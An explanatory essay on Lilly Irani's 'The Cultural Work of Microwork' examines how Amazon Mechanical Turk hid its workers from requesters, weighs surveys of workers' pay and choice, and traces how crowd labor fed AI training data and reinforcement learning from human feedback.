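# Lilly Irani's "The Cultural Work of Microwork" and hidden labor in computing

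## Mechanical Turk and how its design hid the workers

In *The cultural work of microwork* (2015), Lilly Irani argues that Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where people did tiny tasks for tiny payments, got work done cheaply and also let the people who hired the workers think of themselves as innovators rather than as managers of low-paid labor. It did this by putting the workers behind code and spreadsheets.

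Microwork is paid work split into very small tasks and handed out online to many people. A task might be labeling a photo, transcribing a few seconds of audio, or copying a phone number off a web page. Irani treats Mechanical Turk, which Amazon ran from 2005 until it closed the service in September 2026, as the emblematic case. Earlier researchers of such markets mostly asked whether the work was fair or who ended up with the value it produced. Irani considers those questions crucial but focuses on what she calls cultural work, meaning how a system affects people's sense of who they are and how they rank. Her argument depends on the claim that the design let a requester (Amazon's word for a person or company that posted and paid for tasks) use thousands of workers without ever encountering one.

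### Irani and her evidence

Irani trained as a computer scientist and worked as an interface designer before earning a doctorate in informatics. She is now a professor of communication at UC San Diego. *New Media & Society* published the article online in November 2013 and in print in May 2015.

"The Cultural Work of Microwork" rests on four years in which Irani was both participant and observer. With M. Six Silberman she ran Turkopticon, a website and browser add-on where workers reviewed requesters. She also attended three crowdsourcing conferences, talked informally with workers and executives, formally interviewed several executives, read what people in the business wrote online, and analyzed Mechanical Turk's design in detail. *Turkopticon*, her 2013 paper with Silberman on the add-on, lists slightly less of what seems to be the same fieldwork: one major conference, two meetups, and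 open-ended interviews with four employers. They also write that they started out highly critical of this kind of work and were "decidedly" biased.

This is good evidence of how the system worked and of how people in a young industry talked about it, though executives who speak at conferences also have something to sell. Irani did not survey requesters, so we can't tell from her study how many saw themselves the way she describes. The study also can't show that the interface caused this self-image. People who go to crowdsourcing conferences may well have thought of themselves as innovators before they posted any tasks, and the study has no comparison group of requesters who hired similar workers and knew their names.

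### Where Mechanical Turk came from

Around the turn of the millennium, Amazon was growing from a bookshop into a store for everything, with many vendors listing their goods on one site. Vendors sometimes uploaded separate pages for the same product, so customers saw the same can opener several times. Amazon's engineers tried to write software to find the duplicates, but gave up. Silberman and Irani write in *Operating an employer reputation system*, a 2016 account of the platform and of Turkopticon, that Amazon then built a site where its own employees looked for duplicates in their spare time at work. This went well, and Amazon later added other kinds of task, a way to pay people, and access for outside workers and requesters.

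IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited* credits the scheme to Venky Harinarayan, an Amazon manager. Like Irani, it says that the engineers called the duplicates problem "insurmountable". The word comes from a patent, where it has a broader sense. Amazon's *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement*, a continuation of the 2001 filing that Irani cites, says that getting a computer to compare two pictures "can appear insurmountable", but the difference doesn't affect Irani's argument.

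The system's design treated workers as a computing resource years before anyone had to market them that way. The patent describes a server that breaks a job into subtasks, sends them to "nodes" (people at their own computers), and collates the results. Amazon even proposed a power rating for the system, based on how many people had registered and how accurate they had been, and compared it to a processor's clock speed.

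Amazon announced the public Mechanical Turk service on November 2, 2005. It described the service as a way for a computer program to ask a person to do something, reversing the usual arrangement (Amazon, 2005). Its tagline was "artificial artificial intelligence". The name came from the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited as an automaton. The machine toured Europe and beat prominent opponents, but a small chess master hidden in the cabinet made the moves.

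Irani's article opens with a scene from September 27, 2006, almost eleven months after Mechanical Turk launched. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented the service to an audience at MIT alongside the storage and processing that Amazon rented out. He called it "human-as-a-service", a play on software-as-a-service, the industry's term for programs that customers rent over the internet. Irani changes the phrase to "humans-as-a-service", meaning human work supplied on demand, as cloud companies supply computing power.

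### What each side saw

Amazon called each unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Requesters posted HITs, and workers chose which ones to do. The requester then approved or rejected each result and paid only for approved work.

A worker who signed in saw a list of available tasks, each with a short description, a price, a sample, and a display name chosen by the requester, which did not have to reveal much. Silberman and Irani report that LinkedIn, working through an intermediary, posted business cards for transcription under the name "Oscar Smith", and that a Google speech recognition project was listed as "Project Endor". Most tasks paid less than fifty cents, and a worker could do hundreds of them without learning what they were for.

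Requesters saw even less of the workers. Beginners posted tasks through a web form, while experienced requesters used an API (application programming interface), a standard way for one program to call on another. With a few lines of code, a requester could send ten thousand questions to workers and collect the answers in the same way a program gets data from a weather service. Requesters got back the output, the time between accepting and submitting the task, and a string of letters and numbers that identified the worker.

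Requesters could also limit a task to workers who lived in certain countries, had passed a test, or had a high approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted. Amazon's site gave workers no such filter for requesters. A product manager told Irani in a hallway that this was Amazon's "prioritization problem". An employee at a crowdsourcing startup said more bluntly that workers were plentiful, especially during the American recession, while Amazon had to recruit requesters and persuade them to learn an unfamiliar system. This explanation is hearsay, but it is consistent with the rules on payment.

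Under Amazon's rules, a requester could refuse to pay for any reason or none. Requesters had to enter an explanation on the rejection form, but they could simply type "X". Amazon told requesters in its terms to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction", but it did not define "reasonable" and disclaimed any role in disputes. Requesters kept the rights to rejected work and could still use it. If a requester neither approved nor rejected the work, Amazon approved it automatically within thirty days.

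A sensible reason to let requesters reject work is that people could otherwise submit junk and get paid. Silberman and Irani grant that rejection deterred this fairly well, but they object that requesters who wanted free labor used the same button, and no outsider could tell the two uses apart.

### Accuracy, speed and scalability

The output of thousands of strangers had to become data a program could use. Irani explains Mechanical Turk's design in terms of accuracy, speed and scalability. For each, she finds that Amazon and the requesters had recast a problem of managing people as a computing problem.

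For questions with a right answer, requesters usually judged accuracy by agreement. They gave the same question to several workers and took the most common reply as "ground truth", computer scientists' term for answers they treat as correct. Peter Cohen, then a director at Amazon Web Services, called this "the most plural judgment". The 2001 patent filing had already described the rule as "majority wins", along with a version that gave more weight to people with a better record. Irani points out that language researchers had traditionally relied on experts to set the standard, so using a vote among strangers changed what counted as correct.

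Requesters couldn't use a vote to check answers about opinion or taste, so they tried to judge the worker instead and weed out anyone clicking at random. They looked at approval rates and slipped in test questions whose answers they already knew. Large requesters kept their own databases of worker IDs, past results and the location of each internet connection, and used them to build blacklists. One man Irani interviewed had posted the code-breaking game Mastermind as a task and found that workers' performance in it predicted their accuracy slightly better than Amazon's approval rate did.

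Employers used country filters as a proxy for cultural knowledge. At one meetup, a group of young engineers who needed workers for marketing experiments joked that they would ask a question about cricket and block everyone who got it right. The question would catch workers in India, where cricket is the favorite sport, who claimed to live elsewhere to get the job. This would reverse the usual quality check, which screens out workers who answer incorrectly. Irani does not report that anyone ran the test.

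Mechanical Turk was fast because its pool of workers was large. An outsourcing firm with a fixed team takes longer on a bigger job, but a bigger job on Mechanical Turk could draw more workers, so in principle ten thousand small tasks took no longer than a hundred. Irani adds that the reality was more complicated, and that the principle held for work already cut into small pieces. The pool spanned time zones, helped by Amazon's ability to pay in gift certificates where it did not pay in dollars or rupees. Requesters never hired anyone individually, but set one filter that admitted everyone who met it. Amazon vice president Luis Felipe Cabrera said in MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (March 2006) that answers on a batch of photographs had come back "outstandingly fast".

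The workforce was smaller and more American than Amazon's figures suggested. In 2011 Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. A few years later, Silberman and Irani collected outside estimates of about 50,000 active workers, roughly three quarters of them in the United States. By those estimates, a requester could reach only about 7,300 workers.

Scalability meant that a requester could use a great deal of labor on Monday and none on Tuesday, and pay only for the data. Workers supplied their own computers and internet connections and trained themselves. Amazon required them to agree that they were independent contractors, with no claim to the minimum wage. Tax reporting was optional for requesters who paid each worker less than $600 a year. According to an early description in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, the service appealed to companies because they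 often had to scrap projects that needed many people, when finding and managing those people cost more than the finished work was worth.

### Management by software

Some of the large requesters were individuals or very small companies using 60,000 workers, and they still had to decide whom to admit, whose work to accept and how to handle complaints. They used software to make these decisions and kept refining it, an approach Irani calls automatic management.

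Dahn Tamir, a large-scale requester, told Irani that reading a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them", so everything had to be automated. If a requester's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-cent task pays for 2.4 seconds of it. Even a decent requester would spend more on discussing whether a rejection was fair than the task was worth.

The head of one crowdsourcing firm, whom Irani calls Rick, told her that his team treated workers' complaints as a signal about the software. If many workers protested a method of checking answers, the team would consider changing it, but they rarely went back and paid the people who had protested. Rick saw pay as the way to steer workers: "You do it like that, not by yelling at them." In practice this meant paying less, or nothing, for output the requester could not use, and leaving workers to learn which tasks to avoid.

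An invented example shows what such a system does to a worker who is right. A requester has 10,000 photos and wants each one labeled "dog" or "wolf". Five workers look at each photo, for two cents a label. That makes 50,000 labels and a labor bill of $1,000, before Amazon's fee. (At the 20 to 45 percent that Silberman and Irani give for 2016, the fee would add $200 to $450.)

Suppose the requester's program accepts the majority answer and rejects the rest. Four workers label a photo "dog". The fifth, who knows wolves, correctly answers "wolf". The program stores "dog", pays the four and rejects the fifth. She loses two cents and, more importantly, her approval rate falls. If she labels 1,000 photos and the majority disagrees with her on 60, she loses $1.20 and her approval rate for the batch is 94 percent. If that brings her overall rate below 95 percent, she can no longer take tasks that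 require that rate.

If the photos are hard, each worker is right 80 percent of the time, and all of them answer independently, the majority is right on about 94 percent of the photos, which might well satisfy the requester. The program rejects roughly 9,280 labels, of which about 1,090 are correct, and pays for about 1,810 wrong ones. The requester saves $186 and doesn't notice that correct work went unpaid, because a careful worker in the minority and a careless one look the same in the spreadsheet. On easier photos, with workers right 90 percent of the time, the program rejects only about 170 correct labels.

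Requesters could instead pay everyone and use the vote only to clean the data. Silberman and Irani describe a cheaper variant that starts with two workers and brings in a third if they disagree, but the dissenter still goes unpaid. It is hard to say how common these practices were. When Irani and Silberman posted a task asking workers what their bill of rights should contain, 35 of the 67 who replied complained that their work was regularly rejected unfairly or arbitrarily. The question invited grievances and the sample was small, so the figure suggests that workers were familiar with the problem but doesn't reliably measure how common it was.

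### Amazon's defense

Sharon Chiarella, the vice president in charge of Mechanical Turk, defended showing requesters only a worker's ID, without a name or face. She told Irani in 2009 that this was efficient because it left requesters with fewer decisions to make, and that it also protected workers from discrimination by race or gender.

Irani replies that the system nonetheless sustained a gendered division of labor in high technology. She points to the history of computing, in which women did the calculating and much of the early programming for male scientists, who got the credit. In her view, Mechanical Turk put a new group of people in the same supporting role. Both could be right, since Chiarella's point was about who gets picked for a job and Irani's is about which jobs carry prestige. Irani gives no figures comparing how women fared on the platform with how they fared in ordinary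 hiring.

Irani's own fieldwork contains a more direct answer, though she doesn't press it here. Amazon hid workers' race and gender but let requesters filter by country, and the cricket joke was about catching Indians who had slipped past that filter. The anonymity was selective because it removed facts that might have led a requester to discriminate against an individual worker, or to show them some consideration, but kept nationality available for sorting.

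### Hidden from requesters, less so from each other

Irani and Silberman at first described the workers' isolation as nearly total. In their 2013 essay *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, published under the joint name Irani-Silberman, they wrote that Mechanical Turk depended on keeping workers apart from employers, journalists and one another. Their claim that workers were kept apart from one another needs qualifying.

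Gray, Ali and colleagues studied four microwork platforms for *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), with surveys in India and the United States and 118 interviews in India, 62 of them with Mechanical Turk workers. They found people helping each other at every stage. Friends vouched for the site in a job market full of scams. Fareed, who supported his family in Hyderabad through Mechanical Turk, had contacts who alerted him to good new work by ringing his phone and hanging up before the call connected, which cost nothing. Joseph, a student in Kerala, could not get an account because his papers showed an old address, so he worked through another man's account and gave him 20 percent of the earnings. The ID that the requester saw was the other man's, not Joseph's.

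To see how far this went, the researchers posted a task that asked workers to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3 percent came through an online forum and 36.0 percent through a search of Amazon's site. The task paid 25 cents for less than a minute of work, which made it worth sharing, so the forum share for ordinary tasks may have been lower. Help with the work itself was rarer. Across the four platforms, only about 5 percent of workers said they would typically ask on a forum or blog when instructions confused them, and about another 5 percent would ask a friend or relative who did the same kind of work. American forums also often shunned workers from India.

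Irani's main claim still holds, because it depends on workers being invisible to requesters, and Amazon's interface showed requesters none of this cooperation. Requesters who wanted to meet workers had to leave the platform. Silberman and Irani report that some talked with workers on the forums, and that three forums had sections where requesters were invited to introduce themselves. Cooperation can also affect accuracy. Majority voting assumes that workers answer independently, and Gray and colleagues warn that correlated answers can skew the result. If three friends discussed a photo and settled on "dog", they would outvote two strangers who had each recognized a wolf, and the requester couldn't tell from the results that the three had spoken.

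## How hidden workers support the image of the innovator

Hiding workers behind code saved requesters time. Irani argues that it also spared them an uncomfortable fact about their own industry. Her argument has four premises:

1. People in high tech prize creative work among equals.
2. Their products also depend on tedious work, such as transcription and data entry, and giving that work to someone in the office breaks the ideal.
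3. Mechanical Turk moved the tedious work out of the office and out of sight.
4. Requesters could therefore see themselves as builders among peers, even while they directed thousands of low-paid strangers.

Irani concludes that Mechanical Turk helped create the difference in status between "innovative" and "menial" workers, rather than just reflecting an existing one. On this view, unequal pay and rights are part of how the industry organizes its work, so a few kinder employers would not fix them.

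Irani draws on other scholars to describe the ideal. Fred Turner argued that Burning Man, a festival whose organizers disapprove of service workers, exemplifies the values of new media companies. Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, predicted that cheap networked computers would let people make things together as free peers. Both describe what people in the industry admired, which is enough for her argument, even though tech offices had bosses and support staff like any others.

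The separation also existed outside Mechanical Turk. Irani, who once worked at Google, told Monika Sengul-Jones in the published interview *Difference Work* that the company gave data processing to temporary workers who had no access to the central campus. Her article mentions a man who lost his job at Google after trying to interview the workers who scanned books. She acknowledges that Google may simply have been punishing a security breach, but she thinks more was at stake, because the workers' conditions contradicted Google's image as a congenial, high-trust workplace.

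### Drawing the line

Irani calls part of this process boundary work. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), used the term for the way scientists pick out certain features of science to distinguish it from other activities and so win authority, jobs and money. One of his examples is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures on science in Victorian London. Tyndall had to compete for esteem with the church and with engineers, since many Britons believed that practical men had developed steam engines and telegraphs without help from science. He described science in ways that set it above both. Gieryn argues that the boundary of science moves, and that people draw it where it helps them.

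Irani describes a line in high tech between innovators and everyone else. She adds that requesters, the people who post the tasks, drew this line by how they divided up the work as well as by how they talked about it. When someone else does the typing, the rest of the requester's job looks more like invention.

Jeff Howe, who wrote *Crowdsourcing*, used Mechanical Turk to get interviews for the book transcribed at a tenth of the professional price. He also described work on the platform as "menial clickwork that we all wish computers could do, but can't", and illustrated a blog post about it with a picture of a primate typing. His description suggests that transcription, a profession when paid at the full price, became brainless work when he paid a tenth as much.

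Irani studies the label "menial" but doesn't endorse it. She writes that people who do such work are creative in practice, but that the label still shapes how others treat them. In the interview, she says that workers ran forums, taught newcomers, and advised employers on how to design tasks, all without pay.

Programmers used jokes to set themselves apart from the workers. Some called Mechanical Turk "the Human API", and others called it a "Remote Person Call", a pun on the remote procedure call, which lets a program run a function on another machine without the programmer thinking about where that machine is or how the function works. Ignoring such details is good practice, because nobody could build a large system while thinking about every part of it. Irani argues that the same habit, applied to people, makes workers interchangeable and largely invisible. But the jokes are weaker evidence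 of what programmers believed, because "Remote Person Call" is only funny to someone who has noticed the person at the other end.

### Keeping the ideal

The remaining discomfort requires what Irani, following the sociologist Bennett Berger, calls ideological work, or reconciling beliefs with circumstances that contradict them. Berger's *The Survival of a Counterculture* describes how people in communes kept and modified their convictions while dealing with everyday problems. Irani finds something similar in a tech office.

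Irani's main case is a 2005 blog post in which Stig Hammond announced the launch of Mechanical Turk. A program that answered email at his workplace had broken, and it wasn't worth fixing because the company was about to change systems. Hammond asked Wamique, a fast-rising member of the support staff, to read the messages and put each file in the right directory. He thought it was "mindless work" and "felt bad about giving it to him". He and his colleagues started calling Wamique the "Human API".

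Irani reads Hammond's guilt as a conflict between treating Wamique as a valued colleague and using him to replace a program. Mechanical Turk could resolve that conflict by having a stranger who had signed up for such tasks do the filing. The reading is plausible, but in the passage she quotes, Hammond gave the work to a colleague, not to the platform. The story therefore illustrates a discomfort that Mechanical Turk could relieve, but doesn't show that it relieved anyone's. Hammond may also simply have felt guilty about wasting a promising employee's time.

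Irani's better evidence comes from what people in the business said about workers they never saw. Some said that workers did the tasks for fun and pocket change. Others assumed that workers lived in poor countries, where they badly needed the money and could buy more with it. Companies put up cardboard cutouts of happy, non-white workers at conferences. The two stories describe very different people, but advocates of crowdsourcing could use whichever suited the moment because the interface didn't show them who the workers were.

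Irani ends her article with CrowdHack, a programming contest that several microwork startups organized at a conference in San Francisco. Teams spent a day building applications that used human labor, and employees of crowdsourcing companies picked the winners. The programmers saw only their peers, while the workers were present only as requests and data in the code. Few trade events invite the people who do the industry's routine work, so their absence alone isn't very telling. One of the entries is more revealing, because it let a programmer in an air-conditioned room pay people in India to go outside and pick up trash.

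### When computers were women

Irani cites the women who calculated and programmed for male scientists as a historical precedent. In early 20th-century America, their job title was "computer", and their work, which included ballistics tables, took great skill. Once electronic machines arrived, the men supplied a formula, and the women worked out how to make a room-sized machine calculate it. Engineers then automated much of this work with programs called compilers.

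Irani concludes from this history that a man at a keyboard could feel he controlled the machine directly partly because the women who used to work between him and it had been removed. She adds that historians of technology largely left these women out, which made it easier to credit invention to the circuits and overlook the people around them. Mechanical Turk put people back between the programmer and the result, but in her view the API preserved the programmer's feeling of control.

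The comparison also exposes a weakness in Irani's argument. The scientists dealt with these women directly, and the women still lost the credit, so people can be given low status without being hidden behind an interface. Requesters might have gone on thinking of themselves as the innovators even if they had seen every worker's name and face.

### The investor's remark

At an industry panel, the chief executive of a crowdsourcing startup asked whether his company was a labor business or a software-as-a-service (SaaS) business. A venture capitalist replied that "SaaS has a higher multiplier in the market", and that he had hoped he was investing in a technology company. Investors multiply a figure such as revenue by this number to estimate roughly what a company is worth. A hypothetical firm with $5 million in revenue would be worth $10 million at a multiplier of two and $30 million at six.

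Irani explains in the interview that investors pay more for software companies because they expect profits to grow without costs growing too. A company that needs more workers for every new customer lacks this advantage, so founders had a financial reason to talk about their automated management and keep quiet about the workers. Irani recalls sitting on a panel with a crowdsourcing executive who had written "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. She took this to mean that a public argument could hurt his pitch for funds.

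The investor on the first panel evidently knew that the company ran on labor, so hiding the workers didn't have to mean deceiving him. It could mean presenting their labor as cheap, plentiful and unlikely to cause trouble. Newlands describes something similar in *Lifting the curtain* (2021), a study of companies that sell AI as an online service. These companies disclose or conceal how much human effort goes into their products according to their commercial interest. According to BI Norwegian Business School's summary of the research, hiding that effort brings in funding and avoids uncomfortable questions.

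### Could low cost explain the hiding?

Requesters who cared only about money, and had no self-image to protect, would still have ignored workers' emails, because reading one cost more than the task paid. Amazon would also still have had its stated reasons for showing only an ID, which were to give requesters fewer decisions and to reduce discrimination. The desire to keep costs low could therefore alone explain most of the hiding that Irani describes.

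Cost doesn't explain the cardboard cutouts, which someone had to pay for, or why Howe and Hammond had misgivings about work that was saving them money. It also doesn't explain why people who wanted to pay workers better still talked about them as a tool. Prayag Narula founded MobileWorks to offer microwork at a more ethical wage than Mechanical Turk, but he evidently still saw the clients as the innovators. He told Irani that he wanted to give clients a workforce "as reliable as their software stack so they can do innovative things". (A software stack is the set of existing programs a developer builds on.)

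Irani also uses the effect on self-image to explain why companies kept hiding workers, which is harder to defend. She writes that if hiding workers is "productive", we can better understand why it persists. But a benefit explains why a practice lasts only if it helps keep the practice going. For example, requesters might have left a platform that made them feel like bosses, and Amazon might have kept the workers hidden because it knew this. Irani gives no evidence of either.

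The way startups are funded supports Irani's argument here. Startups that look like software companies get better terms from investors, so they can outgrow those that look like temp agencies, however their founders feel about it. Gieryn contrasts theories in which ideology eases the strains in someone's role with theories in which it serves their interests, and he agrees with the anthropologist Clifford Geertz that it can do both. Hammond's guilt is an example of strain, and the investor's remark is an example of interest. Interest seems to explain better than strain why startups kept their workers out of view. It is a less convincing explanation for Amazon, which designed the interface, because Mechanical Turk was a tiny part of a very large public company.

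### Do executives and bloggers speak for requesters?

For a 2016 report, Pew Research Center studied the tasks posted on Mechanical Turk during one week of December 2015. It identified 107 academic groups and 91 businesses among the requesters. (Pew describes these as 36 and 31 percent of the tasks posted, but the percentages fit the number of requesters, and five businesses alone posted 53 percent of the tasks.) Nearly nine in ten of the academics' requests were surveys.

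A typical requester may therefore have been a researcher who ran one survey. Researchers often want anonymous participants for their own reasons, and they have a different professional image to maintain. Most tasks, however, came from heavy users, and Irani's interviews with large-scale requesters and executives are more informative about them. Even so, the busiest business in the week Pew studied mostly wanted people to read sales receipts, and we don't know whether anyone there felt like an innovator.

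In *Interrupting invisibilities*, Irani and Silberman report that some computer scientists and industry researchers voiced discomfort with crowdsourcing at conferences, and that they found allies among startup founders. This fits the claim that the work troubled people, and suggests that the interface didn't reassure everyone.

### Did workers choose the work?

The usual reply to complaints about low pay was that nobody forced workers to take part. One chief executive said it was hard to coerce anyone through a computer screen. Irani answers that he was guessing, because he couldn't see where or why people were working, and that a significant minority relied on Mechanical Turk as a main source of income.

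The most favorable evidence for the reply comes from *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* (Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023), which reports two surveys of American workers. In December 2019, 7.5 percent of the 2,026 people surveyed described their time on the platform as full-time work, 36.7 percent as part-time work and 55.8 percent as paid leisure. About a fifth used the money for essential expenses. In March 2020, workers said on average that 85 percent of requesters treated them fairly, compared with 74 percent of employers elsewhere.

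All the authors worked for CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk, so they had an interest in the answer. They disclosed this, and their sampling was better than most. Surveys on the platform usually take whoever responds first, which favors people who are on it all day. Moss and colleagues instead sampled at random from 43,274 recent workers, in proportion to how experienced the workers were. As a result, about a third of the sample had completed fewer than 100 tasks. Even among the most experienced, no more than 20 percent called their work on the platform full-time. But if the 7.5 percent holds for the whole list, it amounts to more than 3,000 people.

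In February 2016, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,370 workers who chose to answer a task it had posted on the platform. A quarter of them earned all or most of their income there, and 63 percent worked there every day. Of the American workers whom Pew asked about pay, 52 percent reported making less than $5 an hour.

Moss and colleagues put average pay at $6.85 an hour in late 2019. They used data from studies run through CloudResearch, so the figure may not hold for businesses' tasks. They also counted only the time between starting and finishing each task, not the time workers spent looking for tasks. For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), 100 workers let a browser plugin record a week of their activity, and a third of their time on the platform was unpaid. If the same was true of the CloudResearch workers, they earned about $4.60 an hour, which is much closer to Pew's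 result.

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, studied data from 2,676 workers and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Moss and colleagues call that figure an outlier and prefer a mean, which gives weight to the occasional well-paid task. All of these figures are below the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

Low pay and survey averages don't establish whether any particular worker had a choice. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) writes that a life-altering illness left her needing to work from home in 2015, when few jobs allowed it, and Mechanical Turk became her full-time job. She rejects the claim that workers simply chose to accept low pay, writing that she "had no meaningful choice". Kauffman later became an organizer for Turkopticon, and we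 can't determine from her account how many other workers were in her position.

In the CloudResearch survey, about 15 percent of respondents said that physical or mental health constraints made it hard to work elsewhere. Moss and colleagues compare this with the 26 percent of Americans who have a disability and infer that the platform did not attract disproportionately many disabled people. But many people with a disability can work elsewhere, so the two figures measure different things. They also report that almost three quarters of the full-time workers would rather keep working on Mechanical Turk than take a job in a shop or restaurant, though people too ill to leave home would presumably say the same.

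This evidence supports Irani's statement that a significant minority relied on the income, though the minority may have been closer to a tenth than a quarter. It doesn't affect her claim about who gets the credit, because contented workers can be as invisible as desperate ones. It does weaken her account of ideological work, because it takes little ideological work to believe something that is mostly true. Requesters who said that people did these tasks for pocket change were guessing, but the guess was roughly right for more than half of American workers in 2019.

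## What the argument says about AI training data

Irani's article appeared nine years before ChatGPT and contains very little about training AI. It is mostly about people who do things that AI couldn't yet do. Producing training data is a different job, so applying her argument to the people who do it requires separate evidence.

### Standing in for AI and teaching it

Irani gives the example of Willow Garage, a robotics company that had Mechanical Turk workers help its "autonomous" robots clean houses. Its researchers said the service could "help us bridge the gap" until software could recognize everyday objects and plan around them. A team at MIT built word-processor extensions that used workers to shorten and rewrite sentences. In both cases, people did the work in place of AI while the product was running.

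The other job is labeling the examples that software learns from. Irani devotes one sentence to this, about "human-classified datasets sometimes generated by AMT workers". She also mentions in passing that companies needed images sorted and that researchers had replaced expert labels with votes. The view that her article critiques how companies make training data therefore comes largely from later readers.

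Labeling data requires less hiding than standing in for software does. A stand-in has to stay out of sight for the product to look automatic, but a labeler finishes before the product exists, so people who use it years later won't meet her even if no one tries to hide her.

The two jobs can overlap, because when workers stand in for AI, their answers can become training data. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers) and the advocacy group TechEquity, makes this point. It also shows that people have continued to stand in for AI, with workers in India remotely running self-checkout stores and technicians guiding "autonomous" vehicles from hundreds of miles away.

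### Luis von Ahn and the ideal of AI

Irani argues that human stand-ins were awkward for AI researchers because they showed how far the field was from its goal. Her example is the computer scientist Luis von Ahn, whose 2005 dissertation was titled *Human Computation*. By her account, he said that using people this way did not threaten AI, but channeled their spare time and energy into "useful work", let people and computers cooperate on a huge scale, and helped keep AI going. Irani calls his explanation ideological work because it reconciled AI's failures with the ideal of an intelligent machine.

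Von Ahn is an odd choice for an article about paid work. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) mention in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* that he pioneered collecting labels through online games, including one in which players labeled images. "Spare time" describes those players better than it describes someone paying rent from Mechanical Turk. His view may have been a good forecast as well as a comforting one, since he was largely right that human labels would advance AI.

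### How strangers' labels became training data

Snow and colleagues tested whether Mechanical Turk workers could replace the experts who usually labeled text for language research. They chose five tasks for which expert answers already existed and collected ten workers' answers for every item. In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated each for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall.

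A single worker agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with one another. But when the researchers averaged workers' ratings, they needed only four workers, on average, to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, while surprise took nine, and even ten couldn't match an expert on fear. A program trained on the workers' emotion ratings could also do as well as one trained on the experts'.

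The 7,000 emotion ratings cost $2, or a fifth of a cent for rating one headline on all seven scales. All 21,690 answers for the five tasks cost $25.82. The workers also caught an expert's mistake. They judged what "president" meant in 177 passages, and their majority answer differed from the official one only once, by nine votes to one. In that passage, the expert had mislabeled the president of Egypt as the president of a company.

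Much bigger projects followed. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of 328,000 photos in which Mechanical Turk workers marked 2.5 million objects. For each photo, eight workers noted which of 91 kinds of object it contained, which took about 20,000 hours in all. Eight workers then marked where each object was, which took another 10,000 hours. Finally, one worker per object traced its outline.

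Tracing took more than 22 hours per thousand objects, or about 55,000 hours for the whole collection. The three stages add up to roughly 85,000 hours, more than 40 years of full-time work, not counting the time spent checking the outlines. At the first stage, if even one of the eight workers saw a dog, the photo went forward as containing a dog, with no majority needed. Later workers dealt with any mistakes.

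ImageNet, an earlier collection, is closer to what Irani describes. In slides from 2017, its creators calculate that one person labeling two images a second would need about 19 years to do the job. They joke about "Miserable Undergrads" and then, under the heading "A Godsend Emerges", introduce 49,000 crowdsourced workers from 167 countries. The team was delighted to have moved tedious work out of the lab. But it also told its audience how many workers there were, which people wouldn't do if their self-image depended on forgetting those workers.

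Krista Pawloski, who began working on Mechanical Turk in 2008 while on maternity leave, describes the tasks from a worker's perspective in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an October 2026 essay for In These Times. Her first job was tagging photos with as many keywords as she could. For a cloud, she might add "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". She once said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day for an anonymous client, whose identity she could guess from the phrase.

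One of Pawloski's favorite jobs was finding brick kilns in satellite images to help track child labor. Other tasks, which helped train software that moderates YouTube, exposed workers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings. Pawloski believes that most of the work she and her colleagues did helped train AI. This is one worker's recollection, but it suggests that training data was a larger part of the work than Irani's single sentence implies.

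### From labels to chatbots

Chatbots need a different kind of label because a question rarely has a single correct answer. A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. People then write examples of good answers, and engineers train the model to imitate them. Next, workers compare several answers to the same question and pick the best.

Engineers use these choices to train a second model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers highly. The industry calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

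A reward model trained on a few workers' judgments can score millions of answers that no worker has read. The chatbot trained on those scores gives users no sign of who made the judgments. No special interface is needed to hide the workers, because their choices have become numbers inside a model.

### When workers used AI

By 2023 some workers were using AI to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, studied this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 1 that year, they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 people.

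To find out which workers had used a language model, the researchers trained a detector on summaries that workers had written for a study published in 2019, before ChatGPT, and on summaries the researchers generated with ChatGPT. In tests, it told the two apart 99 percent of the time. Of the 46 new summaries, the detector rated 21 (46 percent) as more likely synthetic than not, and 15 (33 percent) as at least 98 percent likely to be synthetic.

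The often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent therefore reflects two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 20 to 45 percent for the strict cut-off and 31 to 61 percent for the loose one. The researchers also recorded keystrokes and found that five summaries involved no pasting. The detector classed all five as human, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

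Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT, and their instructions didn't forbid using it. They warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of task. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) nonetheless reported that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI, which a study of 44 people doing one task can't show.

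A larger follow-up makes the basic finding more credible. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same kind of task to workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. They estimated that about a third of the first 168 workers used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate fell from 28 percent with no restrictions to 16 percent when they told workers not to use one and showed the text as an image to prevent copying.

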